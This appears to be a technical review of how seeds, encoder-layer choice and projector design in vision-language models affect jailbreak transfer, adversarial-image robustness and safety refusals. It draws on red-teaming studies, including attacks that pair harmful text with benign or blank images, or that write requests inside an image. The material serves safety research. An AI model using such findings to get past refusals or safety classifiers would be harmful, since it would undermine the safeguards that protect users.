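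The 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model were still about 93% as effective on a model from another training run on the same data. A developer who retrains a model should expect most strong jailbreaks to keep working, though their ranking may change.

### Why using the same seed is not enough

Training both variants with the same seed may not remove this variation. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with identical starting weights and data order. The weights began to differ at the first training step, probably because of rounding differences on the GPUs. By the end, they were about 94% as far apart as the weights of runs with different seeds.

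After safety training, models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844 on average. With the same data recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models that shared one pretraining run correlated at 0.985. Matching the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those last two figures. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order had no detectable effect.

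Shorter training is easier to reproduce. When the team repeated only the safety training, with the same base model and seed, the correlation was indistinguishable from 1. But two variants with different designs diverge by much more than rounding error at the first step, so a shared seed is unlikely to keep their training runs similar.

### Applying the results to vision-language models

These results come from small text models in one family, with the same architecture and very similar safety training. The gap between shared and separate pretraining runs also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but nobody has tested it at the size of current commercial models. Compute is one obstacle, and Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Their judge also counted many refusals as compliance, and correcting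 for this with human labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Image-side variants that start from the same language model avoid variation from pretraining, but the result then applies only to that model. The closest available estimate of the remaining variation is the 2.1 points from the post-training seed. The variation could be larger, because that seed changed only the order of the examples, while a new projector also starts from random weights. Tokenizer comparisons are subject to variation from pretraining as well as post-training.

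### Image attacks rarely carry over

Attacks with specially made images are even more specific to one model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on almost all the others, even those that shared that model's image encoder or language model.

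The attack carried over only between nearly identical models, and only partly. One image raised a score for harmful and useful answers to about 87.5% on the model it targeted. On three models with the same starting weights as the target but extra training data, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40 and 60%. After the target was trained for two more passes through its data, the image raised its score only from 30% to about 40%.

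The attack image did not transfer at all between two versions of one model that differed in a common default. One version was trained in two stages, like LLaVA, and the other skipped the projector-only stage. Earlier work had found that both procedures perform equally well. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the way image features enter the language model is critical to whether an attack transfers. But this comparison used only one model of each kind, so changing the random seed alone might also have prevented transfer.

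If an attack image made for the current default fails on a new variant, that is almost no evidence that the variant is safer. Every model that the team directly attacked produced harmful answers. A fair comparison would use attacks developed for each variant with equal effort.

### A proposed prompt-level test

The t-test in the worked example asks whether one variant fails more often. The test below is a proposal for finding out whether the variants fail on different prompts. It extends Chang and colleagues' method to design choices:

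1. Train several runs of each variant from the same language model, with a different seed for each run, and include the full safety training.
2. Collect repeated responses from every run to the same jailbreak prompts, and calculate the non-refusal rate for each prompt.
3. Calculate the corrected correlation for every pair of runs.
4. Subtract the average correlation between runs of different variants from the average correlation between runs of the same variant.

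If the result, D, is close to zero, changing the design affects the pattern of failures no more than changing the seed does. If D is clearly positive, the design has an effect of its own.

In published results, D is 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032 for the data recipes. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public sources. Models from separate pretraining runs correlated at 0.814 when both had the old examples and 0.788 when both had the new ones, but at only 0.470 when one had the old and the other the new. This makes D about 0.33, ten times its value for the data recipes. The test can therefore detect a design change that matters, although this one was drastic enough to also cut the non-refusal rate from 49% to 25%.

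Each run appears in several pairs, so an ordinary t-test on the correlations would be wrong. A permutation test avoids this problem by recalculating D for every way of dividing the runs into two equal groups. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a D at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per variant, there are only 10 possible divisions, so p can't be below 0.10. Four runs per variant allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.029, so four is the minimum for reaching the usual 0.05 threshold. At the 40 GPU-hours per run in Chen and colleagues' study of encoder layers, those eight runs would take 320 GPU-hours, plus any safety training.

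Twenty responses per prompt may be more than the test needs. If reliability is 0.945 with 20 responses, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.81 with five. The choice of prompts matters more, because if a model refuses nearly all of them, the correlation depends on the few it doesn't refuse. Chang and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' limits of 10% and 90% to the average non-refusal rate, and also required a reliability of at least 0.7.

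The test cannot replace a comparison of overall rates. If variant B answered every jailbreak prompt 5 percentage points more often than variant A, the correlations would not change. Conversely, two variants can fail equally often but on different prompts. A collection of jailbreaks found on the old default would then make the new variant look safer than it is, so the developer would need to search for new ones before release.

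## Which layer of the image encoder to read

LLaVA-1.5's image encoder produces a usable set of patch vectors at each of its 24 layers. In early layers, the vectors mostly describe edges and other fine detail around each patch. In later layers, they describe parts of objects and then whole objects, in a form that is easier to relate to words. Chen and colleagues compared the layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The layers fell into three groups, with similar vectors within each group: 1 to 12, 13 to 20 and 21 to 24.

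CLIP's training loss compares captions with only a single summary vector from the image encoder's last layer. The last layer computes this summary from the second-to-last layer's patch vectors, so the loss depends on them. It doesn't depend on the last layer's own patch vectors, so nothing directly trains those to keep local detail. Chen and colleagues think this training suppresses local detail most strongly in the last layer.

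### A default chosen on ScienceQA

Liu and colleagues measured the 0.96-point gain behind LLaVA's default on a version of the model they fine-tuned on ScienceQA, not on the general chatbot that other developers copied.

ScienceQA is also a weak test of an image encoder. Without seeing the images, GPT-4 correctly answered 71% of the questions that came with one. In the same experiments, replacing LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter language model with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy by only 1.08 points, so the benchmark was not very sensitive to a much larger change either.

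### Accuracy at other layers

*Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the layer study, concludes that deep layers are best for reading text, while earlier ones are often better for counting and locating objects. The table gives some scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter models, each trained on the layer shown.

| Ability (benchmark) | Layer 18 | Layer 23 (default) | Layer 24 (last) | Best of all 24 |
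|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 31.4 | 33.7 | 30.6 | Layer 23 |
| General multiple choice (MMBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 32.7 | Layer 23 |
| Real-world scenes (RealWorldQA) | 39.5 | 45.4 | 43.9 | Layer 23 |
| Complex questions about scenes (GQA) | 54.4 | 54.6 | 53.6 | Layer 20 (54.8) |
| Spatial relations and depth (CV-Bench) | 47.3 | 44.3 | 46.7 | Layers 18 and 20 (47.3) |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO) | 17.0 | 17.1 | 17.1 | Layers 17 and 20 (18.5) |
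| Not inventing objects (POPE) | 84.3 | 84.0 | 83.7 | Layer 22 (84.8) |

The default performs well overall, and it also beat the last layer with larger language models of 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. But the smaller gaps may not be reliable. Layer 21 scored 0.95 on MMBench, while the layers on either side scored 26.0 and 23.3. Since neighbouring layers hold similar information, the low score is more likely due to a bad training run than to anything special about layer 21. On CV-Bench, the last layer beat the default by 2.4 points with the standard training data but lost by 4.5 and 5.6 points with two larger datasets. Extra data also cut layer 18's lead over the default from 3.0 points to 0.6.

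In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the default on two newer models that accept video as well as images. They changed which layer each model reads, without retraining. LLaVA-Video has a 27-layer SigLIP encoder, and Video-LLaVA has a 24-layer CLIP encoder. Both models normally read the second-to-last layer.

| Task | LLaVA-Video, default | LLaVA-Video, best layer | Video-LLaVA, default | Video-LLaVA, best layer |
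|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 87.6 | 88.9 (27) | 59.6 | 59.6 (23) |
| Not inventing objects (POPE) | 86.6 | 87.0 (27) | 79.8 | 80.5 (22) |
| Counting and position (CV-Bench 2D) | 68.5 | 70.2 (27) | 49.9 | 53.2 (20) |
| Depth and distance (CV-Bench 3D) | 82.0 | 83.2 (27) | 57.3 | 58.8 (21) |
| General reasoning (MMStar) | 57.2 | 58.1 (27) | 32.4 | 33.0 (21) |
| Recognising actions in video | 59.5 | 61.0 (25) | 32.0 | 33.0 (22) |
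| Estimating gaze in video | 56.0 | 57.7 (23) | 36.4 | 37.0 (21) |

Another layer beat the default in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was the CLIP model on ScienceQA, the benchmark that LLaVA's developers used to choose the default layer.

That count makes the default look worse than it is. The best of two dozen layers will usually beat any particular one slightly, even if several are equally good. Video-LLaVA's gain on MMStar is 9 answers out of 1,500, and its gain on action recognition is 5 out of 500. The result for LLaVA-Video is more convincing because the last layer scored highest on all five image benchmarks. The model had never trained on that layer, so switching to a nearby layer after training does not always harm performance.

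The team also looked for a cheap way to find good layers. For each layer, they averaged the patch vectors of each of 100 sample inputs and measured how evenly the resulting vectors spread across different directions. The measure is

−Σ λ log λ / log min(N, d)

where each λ is the share of the variation in one direction, N is the number of inputs and d is the length of the vectors. It runs from 0, when all the variation lies in one direction, to 1, when it is spread as evenly as possible. The three top-ranked layers included the best one in all seven tasks for LLaVA-Video, but only two of seven for Video-LLaVA. Simply picking the last three layers would also have found the best one in 9 of the 14 cases.

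Some developers combine several layers instead of choosing one. Dense Connector takes layers at regular depths and EVLM takes the whole second half of the encoder, according to *Multi-Layer Visual Feature Fusion in Multimodal LLMs* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Lin, Chen and colleagues call such selections arbitrary, and got their best results by taking one layer from each of the early, middle and late stages. Chen and colleagues combined layers 3, 18 and 23, which raised the MMBench score from 35.3 to 49.2 and the TextVQA score from 33.7 to 37.7. Bachu and colleagues warn that combining layers also widens the range of inputs that safety training has to cover.

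### Harmful answers after a change of layer

Bachu and colleagues tested that concern on already trained LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision models. They ran an image through the encoder, took the vectors from a chosen layer and passed them through the existing projector. In every test, they paired a harmful written request with a harmless, usually unrelated image, so the model did not need the image to answer.

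They used three test sets for LLaVA-1.5. The first was a custom set that combined 10 harmful requests with 10 images, the second paired requests from the AdvBench benchmark with everyday photographs, and the third came from a collection of red-team questions. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified each answer as harmful or not, and Google's Perspective API scored its toxicity. Three volunteers also judged a sample of answers without knowing which layer had produced them. The table shows results averaged over groups of eight layers, before any additional safety training.

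| Test set | Layers | Attack success, Llama Guard | Attack success, human judges | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 1–8 | 75.4% | 29.5% | 8.2 |
| Custom | 9–16 | 70.0% | 55.1% | 12.9 |
| Custom | 17–24 | 48.5% | 66.0% | 11.0 |
| AdvBench | 1–8 | 83.3% | 39.7% | 7.0 |
| AdvBench | 9–16 | 53.5% | 83.3% | 5.6 |
| AdvBench | 17–24 | 51.2% | 64.4% | 6.0 |
| Red-team | 1–8 | 53.8% | Not reported | 9.0 |
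| Red-team | 9–16 | 49.3% | Not reported | 8.4 |
| Red-team | 17–24 | 48.6% | Not reported | 6.3 |

According to Llama Guard, early layers were the most dangerous on all three sets, although the differences on the red-team questions were small. The human judges, by contrast, rated early layers the least harmful on both sets they saw. On the custom set, they rated the late layers, which include the default, the most harmful.

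The likely reason is that early layers made the model much less capable. On VQA-v2, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, average accuracy was 74.1% with layers 17 to 24, 47.3% with layers 9 to 16 and 24.8% with layers 1 to 8. Early layers sometimes produced incomplete or incoherent answers. Llama Guard marked some empty responses as harmful, including a single Cyrillic letter and a claim that the model could help, with no usable instructions. A person would be less likely to count these as successful attacks. The reward model that Bachu and colleagues trained on human preferences also scored the early layers' answers highest on all three sets.

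The human results have their own weakness, which is a small sample. Each volunteer judged 200 answers. If these were split evenly across the three layer groups, the two test sets and the models before and after extra training, each percentage would be based on about 17 answers. The volunteers did agree closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Toxicity scores are a poor substitute for either. Perspective gave 42 to a refusal that repeated the wording of a harmful request and 1.7 to a plain "I'm sorry." A model could therefore lower its score just by refusing more briefly.

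For LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2, attack success and toxicity varied irregularly from layer to layer. In the LLaVA-NeXT examples, the model refused requests when reading its default layer but answered them when reading layer 10, 11 or 12. One Llama 3.2 answer presented as harmful only misdescribed a picture of a television, so some of that model's variation may also reflect confusion.

On 150 harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest, LLaVA-1.5 refused 8.4% with early layers, 2.7% with middle layers and 2.9% with late ones. Early layers also made the model less safe by Llama Guard's count. A lower threshold for answering could not explain both changes, because it would have reduced refusals of harmless questions.

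### Why changing a layer differs from retraining

Bachu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more plausible one is that the language model receives vectors unlike any it was trained on, and its refusals do not carry over to them. The other is that harmful information is distributed unevenly across the encoder's layers, but the images were harmless, so the encoder had no harmful information to pass on.

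Retraining could remove this problem entirely, as a simple example shows. Suppose one property of an image, z, ranges from −1 to 1. Layer 23 stores it as z, while layer 18 stores it as −3z. A projector trained on layer 23 learns to multiply by 1, so the language model always receives a number between −1 and 1. If someone switches the finished model to layer 18, the language model receives numbers between −3 and 3, with the wrong sign. But a projector trained on layer 18 would learn to multiply by −1/3, so the language model would receive the same numbers as before. The switched model might answer harmful requests that both properly trained models refuse.

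Real layers also differ in what information they keep, and retraining cannot restore detail a layer has lost, so two retrained models could still differ in safety. Bachu and colleagues didn't test this. They present their result as a blind spot in safety training that could affect anyone who stops the encoder early to save computing time, not as a new kind of jailbreak.

The size of the layer's effect is also uncertain, because a blank image alone roughly doubled LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A useful control would replace the image vectors with random ones of similar size. If attack success rose just as much, the choice of layer would matter less than the input's unfamiliarity.

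### Training refusals at another layer

The proposed remedy is layer-wise preference training, or L-PPO. It applies standard PPO to harmful requests paired with harmless images, but the language model receives vectors from the layer that needs protection.

Let K be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and let A be how far its reward exceeded expectations. Training minimises the average of

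max(−K·A, −clip(K, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip keeps K between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a good answer by more than 20% in one update brings no further benefit, which discourages sudden large changes. The only difference from ordinary PPO is the layer used to calculate K.

Bachu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 this way on a custom set of red-team questions. On held-out questions from that set, the attack success rate as judged by Llama Guard fell from 53.8% to 18.4% for early layers, from 49.3% to 9.6% for middle layers and from 48.6% to 3.5% for late layers. The gains were smaller on AdvBench, where the rate for early layers fell only from 83.3% to 67.9%. The human judges also saw large improvements, with the rate for late layers on the custom set falling from 66.0% to 12.7%.

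The paper reports reductions of up to 48% in attack success, but no entry in its results matches that figure. The largest fall, as measured by Llama Guard, is 45 percentage points. Averaged over the three test sets, the attack success rate fell from 59% to 30%, or by about half.

The model kept most of its usefulness. With late layers, accuracy on VQA-v2 fell by 0.8 points and refusals of harmless questions rose from 2.9% to 3.2%. Those refusals fell from 8.4% to 6.5% with early layers. The remedy has only been shown to work one layer at a time, and Bachu and colleagues leave protecting all layers at once to future work.

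These gains show that the language model can learn to refuse when it receives vectors from an unfamiliar layer. This fits the explanation that its original training did not cover those vectors, but it does not establish that lack of coverage was the main cause. Late layers improved more than early ones on two of the three test sets, although their vectors are closer to those the model was originally trained on. LLaVA-1.5 also had little safety training with images, so extra training might have helped at any layer.

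A developer could separate these explanations by applying ordinary PPO at the default layer and then testing the other layers. If attack success fell just as far at every layer, the layer-specific part of the method would be unnecessary. Bachu and colleagues instead compared L-PPO with supervised fine-tuning. Average attack success on the custom set fell from 64.6% to 55.1% with supervised fine-tuning and to 38.0% with L-PPO. This comparison doesn't show whether the choice of layer during training mattered.

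### The missing experiment

Chen and colleagues retrained models on different layers but measured only capability. Bachu and colleagues measured refusals but did not retrain the projector. An experiment that combines the two could work as follows:

1. Train models on layers 20, 22, 23 and 24, starting from the same language model and giving each the same safety training with images.
2. Repeat each with four seeds.
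3. Check whether the variants are equivalent on each relevant ability.
4. Test them on harmful and borderline harmless requests, with harmless images, blank images and requests written inside the image.

At the scale of Chen and colleagues' small models, the 16 runs would take about 640 GPU-hours, plus the time for safety training. The capability check may be the hardest part to pass, because in their results the default beat the other three layers by 1.7 to 3.1 points on TextVQA. With a larger training set, its lead over the last layer shrank to 0.3 points, but the gap on CV-Bench grew to 4.5 points.

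The blank images would still be informative even if the variants fail that check. They contain no text, so if the variants answer harmful written requests differently when paired with blank images, the difference could not come from one variant reading text in images better.

The developer could also use the same models to test Bachu and colleagues' explanation, by running each finished model with the layer it was trained with and then with the others. The invented attack success rates below show the results to expect under each of two explanations, using layers 18 and 23 to make the contrast clearer.

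| Layer used in training | Layer used in the test | If unfamiliar vectors are the cause | If layer 18 is itself less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 23 | 20% | 20% |
| 23 | 18 | 45% | 45% |
| 18 | 18 | 20% | 45% |
| 18 | 23 | 45% | 20% |

Bachu and colleagues' main experiment covers only the kinds of comparison in the first two rows, where the predictions are identical. The third row matters most to a developer choosing a layer for a new model. A rate near 20% in that row would mean retraining had removed the problem, while a rate near 45% would be a reason to avoid layer 18 even if its benchmark scores were just as good.

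## How image features are passed to the language model

A projector must convert the encoder's vectors before the language model can use them, whichever encoder layer they come from. Projector designs differ mainly in how many tokens they produce and in whether each token describes one place in the image or draws on the whole image.

### The main designs

LLaVA-1.5's projector processes each patch separately. It multiplies the patch's 1,024 numbers by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result and multiplies by a second matrix. This produces the 4,096 numbers that the language model takes as input for each token. The two matrices have about 21 million weights in total. Each patch becomes one token, so the language model receives 576 tokens per image.

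Pooling shortens the sequence by averaging each block of neighbouring patches. Blocks of 2 by 2 leave 144 tokens, and blocks of 4 by 4 leave 36. Averaging loses the differences within a block. For example, patches with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 give the same result as four patches with the value 4. Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches before passing the result through a two-layer network, according to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025). Such merging usually joins the vectors end to end, so the network still receives all four values. Another design, the C-Abstractor, combines neighbouring patches using learned weights.

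Query-based projectors, such as the Q-Former and the resampler, produce a fixed number of tokens however many patches come in. InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, uses a Q-Former with 32. Each output token starts as a learned vector called a query. The projector computes a key and a value from every patch, scores each key against the query, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values:

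output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with a = softmax(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. If there were only two patches and their scores were 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. Every output token can therefore draw on the whole image. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also reads the user's instruction, so the same photograph produces different tokens for different requests.

Cross-attention lets text tokens draw information from the image without putting image tokens in the language model's input. Flamingo, an early example, does this through extra layers at several depths of the language model. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) says that developers now use cross-attention less because it requires a lot of computation.

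### Does the design affect capability?

*MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024), an influential study from Apple, compared average pooling, a query-based projector and the C-Abstractor, using 64 or 144 tokens and two image sizes. More tokens and larger images improved the scores, but the study concluded that the type of projector had "little effect". After instruction tuning, all three designs scored about the same with 144 tokens and 336-pixel images. However, all three compress the image, so the comparison does not show what a model loses when 576 tokens are reduced to 144.

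Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Preserve or To Compress*, included the uncompressed design. They trained each model with LLaVA-1.5's data and the same encoder, and sorted the test questions by the kind of perception they require. These are the results for 336-pixel images:

| Projector | Tokens | Whole scene | Fine detail | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 576 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
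| C-Abstractor | 144 | 74.1 | 63.1 | 59.4 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 74.5 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 68.0 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

With compression, the models mostly lost fine detail, and the Q-Former did worst on everything. Lin and colleagues suggest that the Q-Former needs more training data. They trained on 1.23 million examples, while InstructBLIP used 130.2 million.

A newer comparison gives this explanation partial support. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared a resampler with a small network that merges patches, using the same encoder, language model, training data and number of tokens for both. When both methods cut the number of tokens to a sixteenth and were trained on 16 million examples, the resampler was only 0.4 points behind. But more data alone does not reliably close the gap. When both cut the number of tokens to a quarter, doubling the data from 4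 to 8 million examples widened the gap from 3.6 to 6.9 points.

The claim that projector design makes no difference holds only in some set-ups. Swapping a Q-Former for a small network often makes a real difference to capability, so the choice is a trade-off. Average pooling and the C-Abstractor perform more similarly, except on fine detail. None of these studies measured refusals.

### Different projectors with similar scores

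Models with the same design can get nearly the same score after very different training. LLaVA-1.5's projector-only training stage uses 558,000 image-caption pairs. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 to 20% of those pairs gave most of the benefit.

They then replaced the stage with a calculation called PORTAL, which uses no captions. It measures the average and the main directions of variation for both the encoder's vectors and the language model's text vectors. It then shifts, rotates and stretches the image vectors until the two sets of statistics match. Suppose the image values along one direction have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, while the text values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An image value of 15 is one standard deviation above average, so PORTAL turns it into 1.

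A model combining Vicuna with the SigLIP encoder averaged 49.0 on 16 benchmarks with the usual projector and 48.7 with PORTAL, after an identical second stage. The 90% interval for this difference, calculated from the published margins of error, runs from roughly −1.0 to +0.3 points, right at the edge of a one-point margin for equivalence. With LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, the scores were 48.0 and 47.4, and the interval extends slightly beyond that margin. However, PORTAL did worse on some tests of reading text and charts, and with SigLIP, a projector left at its random starting values averaged only 40.5.

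The random seed also affects the projector's weights. Gröger and colleagues trained two projectors on the same captions from different starting weights. Both scored about 80 on a captioning measure, but a projector made by averaging their weights scored 0.7. The two could still behave alike, because reordering a network's internal units leaves its output unchanged, yet averaging the original with the reordered copy can produce a network that performs badly. A test of refusals would be more informative, and the PORTAL models would be good candidates because their scores are close.

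### Perturbed images and the Q-Former

In *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether the projector affects robustness to altered images. They took 2,000 questions about pictures and made small changes to the pictures' pixels, designed to disturb the output of either the encoder or the projector. The table shows accuracy for one of their two methods.

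| Model | Image tokens | Original images | Encoder targeted | Projector targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, pooled | 144 | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, pooled | 36 | 73.1 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 32 | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
| InstructBLIP-XXL | 32 | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B scored within two points of each other on the original images but 30 points apart on images altered to target the projector. Pooling LLaVA's image tokens down to 36 did not reproduce InstructBLIP's weakness. Zhang, Xie and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the Q-Former's structure rather than the small number of tokens. They recommend uncompressed projectors for high-security uses, with pooling where computing costs matter.

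The pooling result is good evidence that having few tokens is not enough to cause the problem. The conclusion about structure is weaker, because the two model families also differ in their encoders and training data. LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, while InstructBLIP uses a larger encoder, ViT-g/14. When the changes targeted only the encoder, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 8.0 points and InstructBLIP-7B lost 30.6, a difference of 22.6. When they targeted the projector, the losses were 6.1 and 34.1, a difference of 28.0. About four-fifths of the difference therefore appeared when only the encoder was targeted. The Q-Former could still account for some of that, since the disturbed vectors pass through it before reaching the language model, but a more fragile encoder would produce the same result.

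Comparisons within each family avoid this problem. With both methods, targeting the projector did more damage than targeting the encoder in all four InstructBLIP models, but less in the LLaVA-1.5 models. This supports the idea that the Q-Former adds some weakness of its own. The extra loss was 3 to 6 points in the two InstructBLIP models built on Vicuna, but 9 to 30 points in the two built on FlanT5, another language model. All four have the same projector design, so the design alone cannot explain the size of the effect.

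To separate the causes, a developer could train each projector with each encoder on the same data. LLaVA and InstructBLIP cover only two of those four combinations. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared four encoders with the same language model but did not examine the choice of projector.

How a model discards image tokens may matter more than how many it keeps. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) studied models that rank image tokens by importance inside the language model and drop the lowest. The more tokens these models dropped, the more perturbed images reduced their accuracy, and the study attributes this mainly to the ranking. Pooling uses the same fixed blocks for every image, so a perturbation cannot change which patches it keeps.

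All these results concern wrong answers, not harmful ones. In one published example, a perturbed photograph leads InstructBLIP to call a polar bear a teddy bear. Attack success could rise or fall. A model that can no longer read an image may fail to follow a harmful instruction written in it, but it can still read a harmful request typed as text.

Disrupting a model's answer also seems much easier than making it give a particular one. Zhang, Xie and colleagues reduced InstructBLIP-7B's score to about 41.8 without using its projector weights or language model. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, images made to draw out harmful answers rarely worked on other models, even those with the same encoder. A projector's weakness to disruption is therefore poor evidence about whether an attacker can make the model give a particular answer.

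### The gap between image and text vectors

The projector could affect whether a model refuses a request. If the projector's output vectors are very different from text vectors, refusals learned from text may not carry over, even when the request itself is in plain words. Researchers call this difference between image and text vectors the modality gap. An unfamiliar encoder layer could have the same effect on refusals.

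Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the gap by comparing the averages and the spread of image and text vectors at every layer of the language model. For a single number per token, the distance would be

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If image tokens had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and text tokens had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance would be (3 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 10. The full measure extends this calculation to thousands of dimensions, sums the results across layers and takes the logarithm.

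Models with larger gaps gave more harmful answers (r = 0.71). This is weak evidence, because a correlation this strong across the paper's five models has a p-value of about 0.18. The models also differed in training data and, in one case, projector design.

More usefully, Yang and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a penalty based on the squared distance between each image token and each token of its caption. They applied the penalty only in the first stage, which trains the projector alone, and kept the encoder, language model and projector design the same. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an answer that a judge model rated harmful.

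| Test | Vicuna, text only | Usual training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES: harmful text with a related photograph | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES: harmful text with an adversarial image | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench: harm shown by picture and writing | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep: harmful request written in the image | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average of all seven tests | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

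This is direct evidence that projector training can affect harmful answers, even without safety examples. The gains were largest when the harmful request was in the text, as the explanation predicts. Making image tokens more like text may stop them from interfering with a refusal, but it does not necessarily teach the model to recognise harm in a picture. The pattern was less clear for ShareGPT4V, a similar model, where the penalty also lowered the FigStep rate from 46.9% to 35.1%.

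Even with the penalty, LLaVA was far less safe than its language model on text alone. Its average score over ten capability benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5, and its accuracy at reading text in images fell from 58.2 to 55.6. The main results don't include refusals of harmless requests, so the model may just have become stricter.

Random seeds could account for part of the average improvement. If they matter as much here as the post-training seed did in Chang and colleagues' text models, the difference between one run of each variant has a standard error of about 3 points. The average fall of 5.6 points is less than two standard errors, but the 16.3-point fall on the first test is too large to dismiss as seed variation.

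It also mattered where the team applied the penalty, so reducing the gap just anywhere in the model is not enough. On the first test, the rate fell only to 63.2% when they applied it to the language model's first three layers and to 63.5% when they applied it to the last layer. On another HADES test, both versions gave slightly more harmful answers than the model trained the usual way.

PORTAL provides a separate test of whether the modality gap causes harmful answers, because by design it matches the averages and main directions of variation of image tokens to those of text. If the gap is a cause, models that start from PORTAL should give fewer harmful answers than models with the usual projector. The two kinds of model have similar benchmark scores, so this comparison would be easier to interpret than the one with the penalty.

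A more powerful projector does not necessarily help image training carry over to new concepts. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) left some concepts out of the training data and tested whether the models could detect them in images. The models succeeded only 1.2% of the time with a linear projector, 2.0% with a small network and 2.2% with an attention-based projector. A language model that refuses questions about a particular weapon may fail to react to a picture of it if the image training never included one.

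### Refusals lost during vision training

Vision training can also weaken refusals of text-only requests, which don't use the projector. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2 Chat, which had already had safety training. They trained it on LLaVA's training data after removing examples that automatic filters flagged as unsafe. On text-only tests, the attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Refusals of the harmless questions in XSTest fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so the model had become more willing to answer both harmful and harmless questions.

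A text-only request never passes through the projector, so this loss must come from changes to the language model's own weights. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the loss grows when developers update a larger share of the weights. A new projector could still have an indirect effect, because the language model adapts to the image tokens it receives during training, and tokens that are harder to interpret might require larger changes. Testing each variant on text alone would show whether this happens.

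Lee and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 96.2% with images and 96.4% on MM-SafetyBench. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 30 to 36% for LLaVA-1.5 on the same benchmark. The two teams used different language models and judges, so the gap is weak evidence about either model's projector.

Safety training can have a larger effect than any projector change reported so far. When Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples that included images into the vision training, attack success fell to 3.1% on the image tests but stayed at 44.8% on text. A separate round of safety training afterwards lowered both to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions. Safety training might remove a difference in behaviour between two projectors, so a developer needs to compare them in the version of the model that users will receive.

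### What a controlled swap needs to hold fixed

A fair test changes only the projector, which is difficult because switching between designs tends to change other things too.

| Hold fixed | Reason |
|---|---|
| Image encoder, encoder layer and image size | InstructBLIP's greater fragility may come from its encoder |
| Number of image tokens | A Q-Former with 32 tokens and a network with 576 differ in two ways |
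| Whether the projector reads the request | InstructBLIP's Q-Former does, while LLaVA's projector does not |
| Language model and which of its weights are trained | Vision training alone can remove refusals |
| Training data, including any used to prepare the projector | A ready-made Q-Former has already learned from other images |
| Safety training, test requests and judge | Each can change the measured rates more than the projector does |

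Pooling and a resampler, both set to 144 tokens, would make a good first pair to compare. Lin and colleagues needed about 74 GPU-hours to train a model with a C-Abstractor of that size. If these two projectors take about as long, training each with four seeds would take about 590 GPU-hours, not counting safety training.

Variants trained on equal data may not be equally capable, because query-based projectors such as the resampler learn more slowly. The developer could train the resampler on more image-caption pairs until the capability scores match, but then the variants would differ in training as well as design. One solution is to test the resampler both with equal data and with extra data. If it gives more harmful answers only with equal data, the likely cause is incomplete training, and a developer with enough data does not need to avoid the design.

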